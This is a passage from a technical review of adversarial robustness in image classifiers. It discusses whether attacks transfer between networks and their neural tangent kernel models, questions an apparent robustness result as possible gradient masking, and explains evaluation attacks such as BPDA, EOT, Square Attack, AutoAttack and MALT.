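where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two inputs. For inputs of length 1, the kernel is 0.5 at an angle of zero, about 0.17 at 60° and 0 at 90°. The factor containing the angle makes it nonlinear in the input.

Tsilivis and Kempe trained the networks on all ten MNIST digits and on CIFAR-10 cars and planes, with a learning rate of 0.01 for 100,000 epochs. The attack budgets were 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. At the same points in training, they compared the loss gradients of the network and the kernel model, then scored attacks from both models on the network.

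On the photographs, the cosine between the two gradients stayed above roughly 0.85. The kernel's attacks lowered the network's accuracy about as much as the network's own FGSM attacks did, and both eventually reduced it to 0%. On the digits, the cosine was at least about 0.7, and accuracy under either attack was at most about 2% throughout training.

This is good evidence that attacks transfer from kernel to network in the lazy regime, but 0% accuracy is not a sensitive measure of how well they transfer. If the budget is more than large enough to fool the network on every image, an attack that loses a fifth of its strength in transfer may still do so. Tsilivis and Kempe also subtracted the initial network's output from the networks' outputs, because the kernel formula omits it, so the comparison is strictly between two centred models. They did not measure how well attacks computed on the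 network work against the kernel model, although the similar gradients suggest that these would transfer too.

### One gradient step fools lazily trained networks

Theory supports the finding that lazy networks are easy to attack. In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) studied networks with random, untrained weights. For a typical input of length $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of inputs, such a network has an output of ordinary size and a gradient that is not small and barely changes nearby. A step of constant length along the gradient therefore changes the sign of the output, although the step is tiny compared with the input. This supports Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation for random networks, whereas Sotoudeh and Thakur's evidence against it came from trained networks.

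Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, extended the theorem to trained networks. They considered two-layer ReLU networks of width $m$ with inputs of length 1, random fixed output weights of $\pm 1$, and initial input weights drawn from a standard normal distribution. They call a network lazy if every hidden unit's weight vector is within $C_0/\sqrt m$ of its initial value. For any given input $x$, with probability at least $1-\gamma$ over the initial weights, every lazy network changes its prediction after one step

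$$\delta = \eta\,\nabla_x f(x), \qquad |\eta| = \frac{C_2}{\|\nabla_x f(x)\|_2^2}$$

taken in the direction that pushes the output towards zero. The width must satisfy

$$\max\left\{d^{2.4},\; C_3\log(1/\gamma)\right\} \le m \le C_4\exp(d^{0.24})$$

and the $C$s are constants that do not depend on $m$ or $d$.

The proof shows that $|f(x)|$ is at most a constant, that the gradient has an L2 norm of at least $\sqrt d/4$, and that the gradient changes by much less than $\sqrt d$ along the step. The output therefore changes by roughly $|\eta|\,\|\nabla_x f\|_2^2 = C_2$, which flips its sign if $C_2$ is large enough. The length of the step is $C_2/\|\nabla_x f\|_2$, which is at most $4C_2/\sqrt d$. To control the gradient, Wang and colleagues showed that only about $\sqrt m$ of the $m$ hidden units can switch on or off for a given input. This is also why the gap between the network's and the tangent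 model's gradients is small in this regime.

The theorem applies to every lazy network of this kind, including one produced by adversarial training, but its conditions are demanding. For MNIST images $d = 784$, so $d^{2.4}$ is about 8.8 million and $\exp(d^{0.24})$ is about 141. No width satisfies both limits unless $C_4$ is above roughly 60,000. The theorem also concerns an attack on the network itself and does not cover transfer to a tangent model.

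In experiments at more realistic sizes, Wang and colleagues trained networks with 1,000 to 100,000 hidden units to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s. Every network had a test error below 1%. The smallest change that fooled them shrank in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$, as predicted. Letting the weights move further made the networks harder to fool.

They then trained networks on PGD examples while keeping the weights within a chosen radius of their initial values. With 784 inputs and an L2 budget of 0.2, accuracy under PGD quickly fell to zero at radii below about $25/\sqrt m$. At slightly larger radii, training could produce networks that PGD could not fool. Robustness on this task therefore seems to require leaving the lazy regime, where the tangent model is reliable.

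### Adversarial training at very large widths

Fu and Wang (2023) proved in *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs* that a fully connected network of any fixed depth stays close to its tangent model during adversarial training if its layers are wide enough. For any input and any finite training time, the largest difference between their outputs goes to zero in probability as the widths grow. The proof requires a smooth activation function, a smooth loss, and limits on the accumulated loss gradients. It also replaces the usual perturbation budget with a gradient search whose learning rate sets the strength of the attack.

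The theorem does not settle whether attacks transfer between the two models. When Fu and Wang train the tangent model, they attack it with the untrained network's gradient at the original image rather than the tangent model's own input gradient, which they call intractable. In the two-input example, the tangent model's gradient $(-11, 5)$ is the sum of an initial part $(-3, 1)$ and a learned part $(-8, 4)$. Fu and Wang's training attack uses only the initial part, while Tsilivis and Kempe's kernel attack uses only the learned part. The theorem also takes the number of inputs to infinity along with the layer widths, but a real image has a fixed number of pixels.

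Fu and Wang used the result to explain why long adversarial training can reduce robustness. For squared loss and small enough attacks, they showed that the tangent model converges to the same function as it would without adversarial training.

They also built infinitely wide models from 12,000 CIFAR-10 images and tested them with PGD. With five fully connected layers and ordinary training, accuracy was 16.24% at a budget of 4/255 and 4.74% at 8/255. A version optimised for robustness reached 29.04% and 21.90%, about the same as adversarially trained networks of finite width (28.70% and 21.05%). So models based on a fixed kernel are not robust by default, but training can make them more robust. This does not contradict Wang and colleagues' theorem, which covers only two-layer networks up to a certain width.

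### How far ordinary networks move

Practical networks usually leave the lazy regime. In *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021) trained three networks and their tangent models to separate the first five CIFAR-10 classes from the last five. The networks were clearly more accurate than their tangent models when the training set was large. With few training images, the weights moved less and the difference was small.

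They also measured how the NTK changed. The kernel's values for all pairs of training images form a matrix, and its leading eigenvectors are the patterns of labels that a tangent model learns fastest. The table shows how much of the true labels' length lay along the first 50 eigenvectors, for the kernel at the initial and final weights.

| Network | Before training | After training | Network's test accuracy |
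|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 26.0% | 63.6% | 67.6% |
| LeNet | 25.8% | 83.0% | 75.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 22.7% | 96.7% | 81.4% |

For a tangent model, the two columns would be identical because its kernel never changes. The change was largest in ResNet-18, the most accurate of the three. Its tangent model also lacked working batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, because the linearisation froze it at its initial values. ResNet-18 and its tangent model therefore differed in more than the dropped second-order terms.

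These measurements show that the assumption behind a small gradient gap fails for ordinary networks, but they do not include attacks, so they cannot show how often the signs of the input gradients disagree. Tangent models are not always less accurate than the networks; they performed better when Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues replaced the true labels with patterns taken from the initial kernel's eigenvectors.

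Linearising the network around weights from later in training can reduce the gap, because the weights change less after that point. Tsilivis and Kempe found that the kernel of a convolutional network changed quickly at the start of adversarial training and became fairly stable after a few epochs. They then replaced the network with its tangent model at initialisation, after 25 epochs or after 50, and continued adversarial training with attacks on the tangent model. Training did not collapse, but it seemed to stagnate, and replacing the network earlier led to a larger difference between clean and robust accuracy.

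### Model similarity and transfer

Attacks may not transfer between a network and its tangent model, even though the two have the same architecture and may use exactly the same weights. Recent work on separately trained networks suggests that general similarity is a poor guide to transfer. Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, compared 20 convolutional networks using centred kernel alignment, which measures how similarly two networks represent the same set of images. No attack's success rate correlated consistently with similarity across the models.

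They trained a decision tree that predicted transfer accurately for black-box attacks and for Carlini and Wagner's attacks. But the success rates of these attacks were nearly all between 90% and 97%, so always guessing the average would also have given a small error. The rates are puzzling because several attacks succeeded 92–94% of the time after transfer, while native attacks averaged 87%. Transferred PGD was more variable, averaging 46% with a standard deviation of 19 points when any wrong class counted as a success.

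Studies of more specific kinds of similarity find a clearer connection to transfer. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Spatial Adversarial Alignment* (2025) describes a way to train a source model to have features more like those of a second network, after which its attacks transfer better. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports good transfer between some pairs of networks with very similar features, but also finds that attacks from adversarially trained source models work on many different architectures, so a source model can be useful without closely resembling the target.

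For a tangent model, it is more relevant to compare input gradients. *RobustBlack* (2024) measured the cosine similarity between networks' input gradients on 1,000 ImageNet images and found that robust networks' gradients were more like those of other robust networks than those of ordinary ones, even when the architectures were very different. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) cites gradient similarity and model smoothness as factors that earlier studies connected with transfer. In the two-input example, the cosine between the network's gradient and the tangent model's is above 0.999 at $w = 1.1$ and −0.35 at $w = 5$, although the two models have the same architecture and weight in both cases.

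## A case study: tangent models that appear robust

The tangent models described so far were mostly easy to attack, but nearly all used the kernels of untrained networks. Loo, Hasani and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training*, took kernels from trained networks instead. PGD often failed to fool the resulting tangent models, although it fooled the ordinarily trained networks almost every time.

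### Two stages of training

Loo and colleagues first trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for $t$ epochs, with $t$ from 0 to 100, using either clean images or adversarial training. This gave a parent network with weights $\theta_t$. They then linearised the parent around those weights and trained the linearised model for another 100 epochs on clean images only. They used both the full tangent model, which starts as an exact copy of its parent, and the centred tangent model, which starts with an output of zero for every image. The centred model inherits only the parent's kernel, so it has to learn the task again. To keep that kernel fixed, they also froze batch normalisation's running averages.

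The choice of $t$ matters because the kernel changes a lot early in training. Loo and colleagues compared the kernel matrices $K_1$ and $K_2$ of two epochs, computed on 500 training images, with the distance

$$S(K_1,K_2) = 1 - \frac{\text{Tr}(K_1^\top K_2)}{\|K_1\|_F\,\|K_2\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The distance is zero if the matrices are equal up to scale. With both ordinary and adversarial training, the kernel came close to its final form within about 30 epochs, but the two kinds of training led to different kernels.

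### Accuracy under PGD

The table shows the results for centred models on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 4/255, averaged over three runs. The last two columns come from another experiment in which the second stage also used adversarial training.

| Source of the kernel | Clean second stage: clean accuracy | Clean second stage: accuracy under PGD | Adversarial second stage: clean accuracy | Adversarial second stage: accuracy under PGD |
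|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 34.11% | 0.00% | 10.46% | 6.27% |
| 100 epochs of ordinary training | 85.06% | 41.41% | 84.85% | 76.15% |
| 100 epochs of adversarial training | 79.65% | 55.46% | 81.23% | 57.50% |

The 41.41% is surprising because no stage of that model's training involved an attack. It varied a lot between runs (±9.75 points). On CIFAR-100, the same procedure gave 14.16%. Tangent models that kept the parent's output had little or no robust accuracy after ordinary training, so the effect depends on centring.

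The 76.15% is higher than the 51.77% that a ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training scored under PGD, with 81.58% clean accuracy. A kernel from only ten epochs of adversarial training, followed by a clean second stage, also beat that network, with 62.09%. Loo and colleagues therefore suggested stopping adversarial training early and switching to a tangent model, which takes only about twice as much computation to train as an ordinary network. They also proposed tangent models as a defence in their own right.

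In that proposal the tangent model is the target, so scoring attacks on it is correct. It would be wrong to quote 76% as the robustness of the parent network, because PGD fools that network on nearly every image.

### How a kernel could be more robust than its network

Loo and colleagues think that the late kernel contains robust features, meaning patterns that still indicate the right class after a small attack. Their explanation for why the network does not benefit from them starts from the way a network builds up its output. For one output and very small training steps, with time measured so that the learning rate is 1,

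$$f_T(x) = f_0(x) - \int_0^T \sum_j \Theta_s(x,x_j)\,\ell'_j(s)\,ds$$

Here $\Theta_s$ is the kernel at time $s$, and $\ell'_j(s)$ is the derivative of the loss on training image $x_j$ with respect to the network's output. These derivatives shrink as the network fits its training images, so most of the output comes from early kernels, and the late kernel adds little, however robust it is. Consistent with this, second-stage training added only a very small term to the output of parents trained for 30 epochs or more. A centred model discards the early kernels' contribution and learns the whole task with the late kernel.

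Several results fit this account. Robust accuracy rose with the age of the kernel and levelled off as the kernel stopped changing. When the second stage used clean training, adversarially trained kernels did better than ordinary ones, as expected if they contain more robust features. The initial kernel had 0% robust accuracy under PGD. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' theorem about lazily trained two-layer networks and shows that PGD can break at least some centred tangent models.

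Loo and colleagues also visualised what each kernel responds to by searching for images whose weight gradients lined up with the leading eigenvectors of the kernel matrix. The images for the initial kernel looked like noise, and those for the adversarially trained kernel clearly belonged to different classes. The ordinary kernel's images showed some edges of objects but were mostly uninterpretable, which is odd because this kernel gave the highest robust accuracy in the study.

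Loo and colleagues write that they "do not have a clear explanation" for the 76%. They offer two guesses, neither of which they tested. The first stage may learn the global structure of the task and leave only local structure for the second. Alternatively, adversarial training may be more stable when it changes only the weights of a linear model.

### The transfer test and its direction

Loo and colleagues also measured how well attacks transfer. They made adversarial examples on ordinary networks, tangent models and centred tangent models from many epochs, then scored all of them on the ordinary network after 100 epochs. Their measure is

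$$\tau = \frac{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{transferred}}}{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{own}}}$$

where the three values of $A$ are that network's accuracy on clean images, on the transferred examples and on examples made with its own gradients. If the transferred attack works as well as the network's own, $\tau$ is 1, and if it has no effect, $\tau$ is 0. For the adversarially trained network in the study, the denominator is $81.58 - 51.77 = 29.81$ points. An attack from another model that left 75.62% accuracy would have $\tau = 5.96/29.81 = 0.2$.

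Examples from ordinary networks and from uncentred tangent models transferred about equally well. Examples from centred models were far less effective, and those from the initial kernel did not transfer at all. Tsilivis and Kempe found that attacks from an initial kernel did transfer, but they used very wide two-layer networks that were well described by their kernels. Loo and colleagues' ResNet-18 had moved far from its initial kernel.

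In this test, the tangent model is the source model and the network is the scoring model. $\tau$ does not measure transfer in the reverse direction, where an evaluator optimises an attack on the network and counts successes on a tangent model. The two directions can give different results because an attack that barely works on its source model may have little effect on other models, while a strong attack from the network might still succeed on the tangent model.

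This also makes a low $\tau$ hard to interpret. Loo and colleagues read it as a sign that the kernel and the network use different features. That must be at least part of the explanation for the initial kernel, because PGD fooled the source model every time and the examples still did not transfer. But for a late kernel, the source model still classified 41% of images correctly under PGD, so some of the changes did not fool even that model. Dividing by the success of the network's own attack does not correct for this.

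### Which gradients did PGD follow?

If the attacks on the centred models followed the parent's gradients, the 41% and 76% would be results for a transferred attack and weak evidence of robustness. The paper's main text does not specify which gradients the accuracy tests used. For the transfer test, Loo and colleagues write that they generated examples "for each of these classifiers", which suggests native attacks, and they leave the details to an appendix. The 0% for the initial kernel also fits a native attack better, since the gradients of an untrained parent contain no information about the classes. Neither point is conclusive, but the code is public, and a rerun that records the source of each gradient could settle the question.

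Even a native attack may be too weak. Loo and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that PGD was designed to fool ordinary networks and is "unproven against networks under centered or linearized dynamics".

### Signs that PGD may be too weak

One reason for suspicion is that PGD fools the best model on only about 10% of the images it classifies correctly, compared with 37% for the network with standard adversarial training. The second stage trains and tests the model with the same kind of attack, so a weak attack could produce this result even if the model isn't robust, as happened with thermometer encoding.

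That argument does not apply to the 41%, since this model never trained on attacks. The results at a larger budget are more informative here. At 8/255, centred models on ordinary kernels kept 32.29% accuracy. Accuracy therefore fell by about 44 points over the first 4/255 of the budget and by only about 9 over the next 4/255. This could mean that PGD works on some images and hardly at all on others, but three runs with a spread of 8 to 10 points are weak evidence for any particular curve.

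The result of a control experiment also has two possible explanations. Loo and colleagues started from a parent with ten epochs of adversarial training and compared the centred tangent model with a centred version of the ordinary network, $f(x;\theta)-f(x;\theta_t)$, whose kernel can change.

| Second-stage model | Distance from the parent's kernel | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
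| Centred tangent model | 0 | 81.73% | 62.09% |
| Centred network, learning rate 0.0001 | 0.014 | 82.11% | 44.99% |
| Centred network, learning rate 0.01 | 0.029 | 82.21% | 44.39% |

They conclude that robustness requires a frozen kernel. Yet a kernel change of 0.014 accompanied a 17-point loss, while doubling the change added less than one point to that loss. The same pattern would also appear if the models were about equally robust and PGD worked better on networks than on tangent models. The kernel distance cannot rule out either explanation, because it compares kernels on unaltered training images and does not measure input gradients.

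### Jumps that the gradient leaves out

Another reason PGD could have trouble with these tangent models is that ResNet-18 normally uses ReLU units. The output of a ReLU network changes continuously with the input, but its derivative with respect to the weights can jump when a unit switches on, and a tangent model is built from those derivatives.

When a single unit that computes $\max(0, wx - 0.5)$ is expanded around $w = 1$, its derivative with respect to $w$ is 0 for $x$ below 0.5 and equals $x$ above it. If training lowers $w$ by 1, the unit contributes 0 to the centred tangent model at $x = 0.49$ and −0.51 at $x = 0.51$. The input gradient at 0.49 is zero, so it does not indicate the drop. Linearising the network has produced a small version of the staircase function.

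A wide network has many such jumps, and together they can make up a substantial part of the slope. The kernel of the two-layer ReLU networks in the previous section was $\left(\frac12-\frac{\varphi}{2\pi}\right)x\cdot x'$, where $\varphi$ is the angle between the inputs. If both inputs have length 1 and $x$ rotates towards $x'$, the kernel rises at the rate

$$\left(\frac12-\frac{\varphi}{2\pi}\right)\sin\varphi + \frac{\cos\varphi}{2\pi}$$

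The first term comes from the growing product $x\cdot x'$. The second comes from more units becoming active for both inputs, which in a network of finite width happens only through jumps. Standard software treats the slope of a jump as zero, so it returns only the first term. It therefore misses about 22% of the true slope at an angle of 60° and about 40% at 30°. Tsilivis and Kempe's kernel attack avoided this problem by using the formula for infinite width, which has no jumps.

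An attack that follows an incomplete gradient may still succeed, as PGD did on the initial kernel. It is unknown how much the jumps matter in a trained ResNet-18.

### A similar case that AutoAttack overturned

Three months before Loo and colleagues' paper, Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, reported another kind of robustness that came from an NTK and did not hold up under a stronger test. They kept the kernel of an untrained, infinitely wide network and changed the training data. Their algorithm ran PGD against the kernel model, adjusted the training images and labels to lower the loss on the attacked images, and repeated both steps many times. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a kernel model fitted to the new data had 60.14% clean accuracy and 36.30% accuracy under PGD.

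They then trained ordinary convolutional networks on the same data, without adversarial training. AutoAttack, some of whose attacks do not use gradients, gave a very different picture from PGD:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple CNN | 72.10% | 67.03% | 0.00% |
| AlexNet | 68.87% | 49.06% | 0.89% |
| VGG11 | 74.88% | 53.18% | 0.27% |
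| ResNet20 | 81.53% | 0.20% | 0.00% |
| Simple CNN, adversarial training on the original data | 58.07% | 31.49% | 26.18% |

The first row resembles Loo and colleagues' best result, with PGD accuracy only slightly below clean accuracy and far above that of adversarial training. In this case, all of the apparent robustness was due to gradient masking. The networks were extremely confident on almost every image, and their input gradients had nearly vanished on the images they classified correctly. Kernel models fitted to the new data also had vanishing gradients.

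Tsilivis and colleagues also retested an older result that Loo and colleagues cite to support their interpretation. Ilyas and colleagues had used an adversarially trained network to build a dataset meant to contain only robust features, and networks trained normally on it resisted PGD. When trained on a version of that dataset, the simple CNN had 52.91% accuracy under PGD and 0.00% under AutoAttack. Robust features may still exist, but this experiment is no longer good evidence that normal training on them produces a robust model.

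These experiments did not test Loo and colleagues' tangent models, which used trained kernels and unmodified images. But they show that PGD can overestimate robustness by more than 60 points for models obtained in a related way.

### Attacks from a network on its kernel model

Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured transfer from networks to kernel models in *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*. They trained small networks to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, computed each network's NTK after training, and used it to train a support vector machine (SVM). This SVM classifies an image by a weighted sum of the image's kernel values with the training images, so it resembles a centred tangent model. They attacked each model with seven steps of PGD, tested the resulting adversarial examples on the other model, and repeated the experiment ten times.

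The SVMs were much more vulnerable than the networks, the opposite of what Loo and colleagues found for ordinary training. As the budget grew, the two models' accuracy also changed differently under several kinds of attack, including the crossed ones. Engel and colleagues present this as a limitation of using kernel models as stand-ins for networks. They show the crossed results only as graphs, so the paper gives no exact figure for how much of the network's attack carried over.

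Engel and colleagues used smooth sigmoid units because attacking the SVM involves second derivatives, for which they considered ReLU units impractical. Their kernel models therefore had no jumps, which may be one reason PGD worked so well on them. But the task, the network and the training method also differed from Loo and colleagues', and any of these could explain the opposite results.

### Experiments that could settle the question

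No published work appears to have tested Loo and colleagues' centred models with AutoAttack or a black-box attack, or measured how well attacks crafted against the parent networks work on them. *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel* (2023) tracked the NTK during several kinds of adversarial training, but its robustness tests used 20-step PGD, which has the same weakness.

The most direct experiment would be to run AutoAttack, including its gradient-free attack, on the centred models. If the 41% fell to nearly zero, as in Tsilivis and colleagues' study, PGD's weakness would explain the whole effect. If it stayed near 41%, the case for robust features would be much stronger. A result of, say, 20% would suggest that both explanations are partly right. The 76% model needs its own test, because its adversarial training could have added masking that the 41% model lacks.

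It would also help to save adversarial examples made on the parent, on the centred network from the control experiment and on centred models from other runs, and score them all on one centred tangent model. If any set fooled the model more often than its own PGD attack did, PGD's weaker result would be due to the model's gradients. The parent's examples would also supply the missing measurement of transfer from network to tangent model. If they failed, the tangent model could still be vulnerable, because it and the parent may have different adversarial examples.

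To test the effect of the jumps, someone could repeat both training stages with a smooth activation function. If the centred models kept their clean accuracy but PGD now fooled them, the jumps would be the likely cause of the original models' apparent robustness. This test is less decisive than the others because changing the activation function also changes the kernel.

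## Attacks that still work when gradients mislead

The experiments that could test Loo and colleagues' models can use an approximate gradient, another network or a random guess to propose a change to the image, or any other method, as long as the target model then scores the changed image. A bad proposal wastes computation, but it cannot make a failed attack count as a success.

### Replacing a broken layer on the backward pass

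Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) is the remedy that Athalye and colleagues developed for shattered gradients. The attacker first finds a smooth stand-in for the layer that breaks the gradient, then repeats four steps:

1. Run the image forwards through the real model, broken layer included.
2. Compute the loss from the real output.
3. Go backwards through the model, using the stand-in's derivative at the broken layer.
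4. Take a PGD step and project the image back into the budget.

If the broken layer is a preprocessing step $g$ that barely changes the image, such as JPEG compression, the stand-in can be the identity function. The gradient of the network $f$ is then

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_u f(u)\big|_{u=g(x)}$$

Athalye and colleagues attacked thermometer encoding with BPDA, replacing each bit's jump with a ramp when computing gradients. On a network with the encoding but no adversarial training, the attack reduced accuracy to 1% at a perturbation budget of 0.015. The designers' own attack had left 50% accuracy at twice that budget.

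Keeping the real layer in the forward pass matters. Suppose a defence rounds a pixel up to the next tenth, and the network is right whenever the rounded value is above 0.55. The pixel is 0.52 and the budget is 0.03. An attacker who removes the rounding gets 0.52 and stops, thinking the model is already wrong, but the real model rounds the pixel to 0.6 and is right. With BPDA the attacker also gets 0.6, and the identity's derivative indicates that darkening the pixel will help. Two steps of 0.01 bring it to 0.50, which rounding doesn't change, and the real model makes a mistake. In Athalye and colleagues' experiments, using the stand-in on both passes was many times less effective against thermometer encoding and useless against PixelDefend. However, BPDA's gradients are slightly wrong, so it often needs more iterations than an ordinary attack.

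BPDA also helps with vanishing and exploding gradients, because the backward pass can skip the long computation that causes them. Another option is to reparameterise the image as $x = h(z)$, where $h$ is differentiable and produces only images that the cleaning step leaves unchanged, so that $g(h(z)) = h(z)$. The attacker can then search over $z$ without differentiating the cleaning step. Defense-GAN's search is imperfect and can change even images from its own generator, so the attack that partly broke it used BPDA instead.

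### Averaging over random draws

For stochastic gradients, the remedy is Expectation over Transformation (EOT). The gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r\left[L(f_r(x), y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_r\left[\nabla_x L(f_r(x), y)\right]$$

At each iteration, the attacker samples the defence's randomness several times, averages the gradients and takes a step. For the earlier pixel, each draw gives a gradient of $+3$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The average of ten draws is positive if at least three of them are $+3$, which happens about 95% of the time.

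Athalye and colleagues used EOT against the random resizing defence and counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong in all ten of ten runs. Accuracy was still 0%. Another paper they studied proposed five image transformations as defences. They attacked cropping and rescaling with EOT alone, and JPEG compression and reduced colour depth with BPDA alone. The two strongest transformations were both random and non-differentiable, so the attack combined EOT and BPDA, which reduced accuracy from over 60% to 0%.

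### Losses that keep their gradient

If the softmax has saturated, the attacker can maximise a different loss. Carlini and Wagner's loss is the negative of the margin. Its gradient is a difference between two logit gradients, so it does not shrink as the model becomes more confident. It still grows and shrinks with the logits, and Croce and Hein point out that an extreme rescaling could in principle mask it too. Their difference of logits ratio (DLR) removes the scale:

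$$\text{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{m(x)}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $m(x)$ is the margin, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits, so the loss needs at least three classes. If the correct class has a logit of 30 and the other two classes have 10 and 0, the DLR is $-20/30 \approx -0.67$. Dividing all three logits by ten does not change the DLR, but it raises the cross-entropy from about $2 \times 10^{-9}$ to 0.17.

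On the same 43 models, Croce and Hein's adaptive version of PGD, APGD, reduced average accuracy to 54.00% with the cross-entropy loss, 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with DLR. On individual models, the margin loss did up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better.

### Restarts and Square Attack

Random restarts can get past a gradient that misleads only near the image, but they can take a great deal of computation. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) compared them with an attack that uses only the model's output scores. The first three rows of the table are for two defences that penalise a network's logits during training. The last row is for attacks with an L2 budget of 2.0 on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, which was trained on L∞ attacks.

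| Model | PGD, one start | PGD, many restarts | Square Attack, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing, MNIST | 62.4% | 4.1% (10,000 restarts) | 6.1% |
| Logit squeezing, MNIST | 70.6% | 5.0% (10,000 restarts) | 2.6% |
| Logit squeezing, CIFAR-10 | 27.0% | 1.7% (100 restarts) | 7.2% |
| Mądry and colleagues' network, MNIST | 79.6% | 59.8% (100 restarts) | 16.7% |

An evaluator who ran PGD once on the first model would have overestimated its robustness by at least 58 points.

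Square Attack is a random search. Its L∞ version starts by adding vertical stripes, one pixel wide, whose colour values are each randomly $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$. At each iteration it picks a square at a random position and sets the change in each colour channel of that square to $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ at random. It keeps the new image only if the margin falls. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. With the default settings for 10,000 iterations and a 32-pixel-wide CIFAR-10 image, their sides start at 7 pixels and shrink to 5 after 10 iterations, 4 after 50 and 3 after 200.

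The square shape suits convolutional networks, whose filters respond to small square patches. For a given number of changed pixels, a square fully covers more filter positions than any other shape. On an undefended ImageNet network, Square Attack needed an average of 73 queries per image. A version that changed the same number of scattered pixels, each with its own random sign, needed 401.

Square Attack never computes a gradient, so flat or shattered gradients cannot mislead it. But it relies on comparing scores, so a defence that adds noise to every output can make it accept bad changes and reject good ones. For randomised models, Croce and Hein averaged the scores over 20 forward passes before comparing them.

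### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein combined four attacks that fail for different reasons:

- APGD on the cross-entropy loss.
- APGD on a targeted version of DLR, which tries to push the image into a chosen wrong class. It runs once for each of the nine highest-scoring rivals.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes a mistake. It repeatedly approximates the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat, also for nine targets.
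- Square Attack with 5,000 queries.

Each gradient attack runs for 100 iterations, and an image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. The table shows the 2020 results for defended CIFAR-10 models from Pang et al., Chan et al., Xiao et al. and Atzmon et al., and for the MNIST network from Mądry et al.

| Model | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
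|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
| Chan | 93.79% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% | 15.5% |
| Xiao | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |
| Atzmon | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% | 43.17% |
| Mądry | 98.53% | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% | 89.62% |

The cross-entropy attack almost completely failed on Pang's and Atzmon's models. FAB did not fool Xiao's model on any image, while Square Attack did better on that model than any gradient attack. Targeted DLR was the most reliable of the four, never more than 12 points behind the best single attack, but using it alone would still have overestimated the robustness of Xiao's model by about 14 points.

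AutoAttack became the standard test largely because it has no settings to tune, so a researcher cannot accidentally weaken it with a poor step size, and scores from different papers are comparable. Croce and Hein recommended it as a minimum test for new defences, and it does overestimate the robustness of some of them.

### Choosing which wrong class to aim for

A targeted attack on ImageNet has 999 wrong classes to choose from, and AutoAttack tries only the nine with the highest scores. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, chose the targets with a local linear estimate. For each of the 100 highest-scoring rivals, MALT computes

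$$\frac{m_j(x)}{\|g_j\|}$$

where $m_j$ is the correct class's lead over class $j$ and $g_j$ is the gradient of that lead. The ratio is the distance to class $j$ if the network were linear, so MALT attacks the nine classes with the smallest ratios. In the earlier example of an input-linearised model with several classes, the runner-up has a ratio of $0.2/1 = 0.2$ and the class further behind has a ratio of $0.5/10 = 0.05$, so MALT would try the second one first. (The derivation is for L2 distances, although the tests used L∞ budgets.)

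MALT uses the linear model only to rank the classes. APGD then attacks the real network, and the attack's success is measured on that network. On five robust ImageNet networks, MALT reduced robust accuracy by 0.02 to 0.06 points more than AutoAttack and ran about five times as fast. On Swin-L, robust accuracy was 59.84% under MALT and 59.90% under AutoAttack. On four CIFAR-100 networks, MALT's advantage was at most 0.07 points, and it ran 3.4 to 3.9 times as fast. MALT succeeded on every image where AutoAttack had succeeded. Two of its extra successes came from targeting the classes with the 18th and 52nd highest scores, which AutoAttack never tries.

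MALT's main benefit is speed, and its accuracy gain is tiny. Melamed and colleagues tested it on networks that already ranked among the most robust, so their results do not show that it could replace AutoAttack on a model like Xiao's, where only Square Attack came close to the true accuracy.

Work presented in April 2026 makes targeted attacks less necessary. In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, Al-Najjar and Jelasity started the attack with cross-entropy and then switched to DLR. On a robust CIFAR-10 network, APGD left 70.28% accuracy with cross-entropy alone, 68.23% with DLR alone and 67.67% with the combination (69.55% in the reverse order). Adding a few early steps that push the image away from its tenth-ranked class lowered accuracy to 67.44% in 275 seconds. Targeted APGD lowered it to 67.29% but took 1,938 seconds. Al-Najjar and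 Jelasity contrast their method with MOS-Attack, a more complex method from 2025 that optimises several losses at once.

### Linear backpropagation

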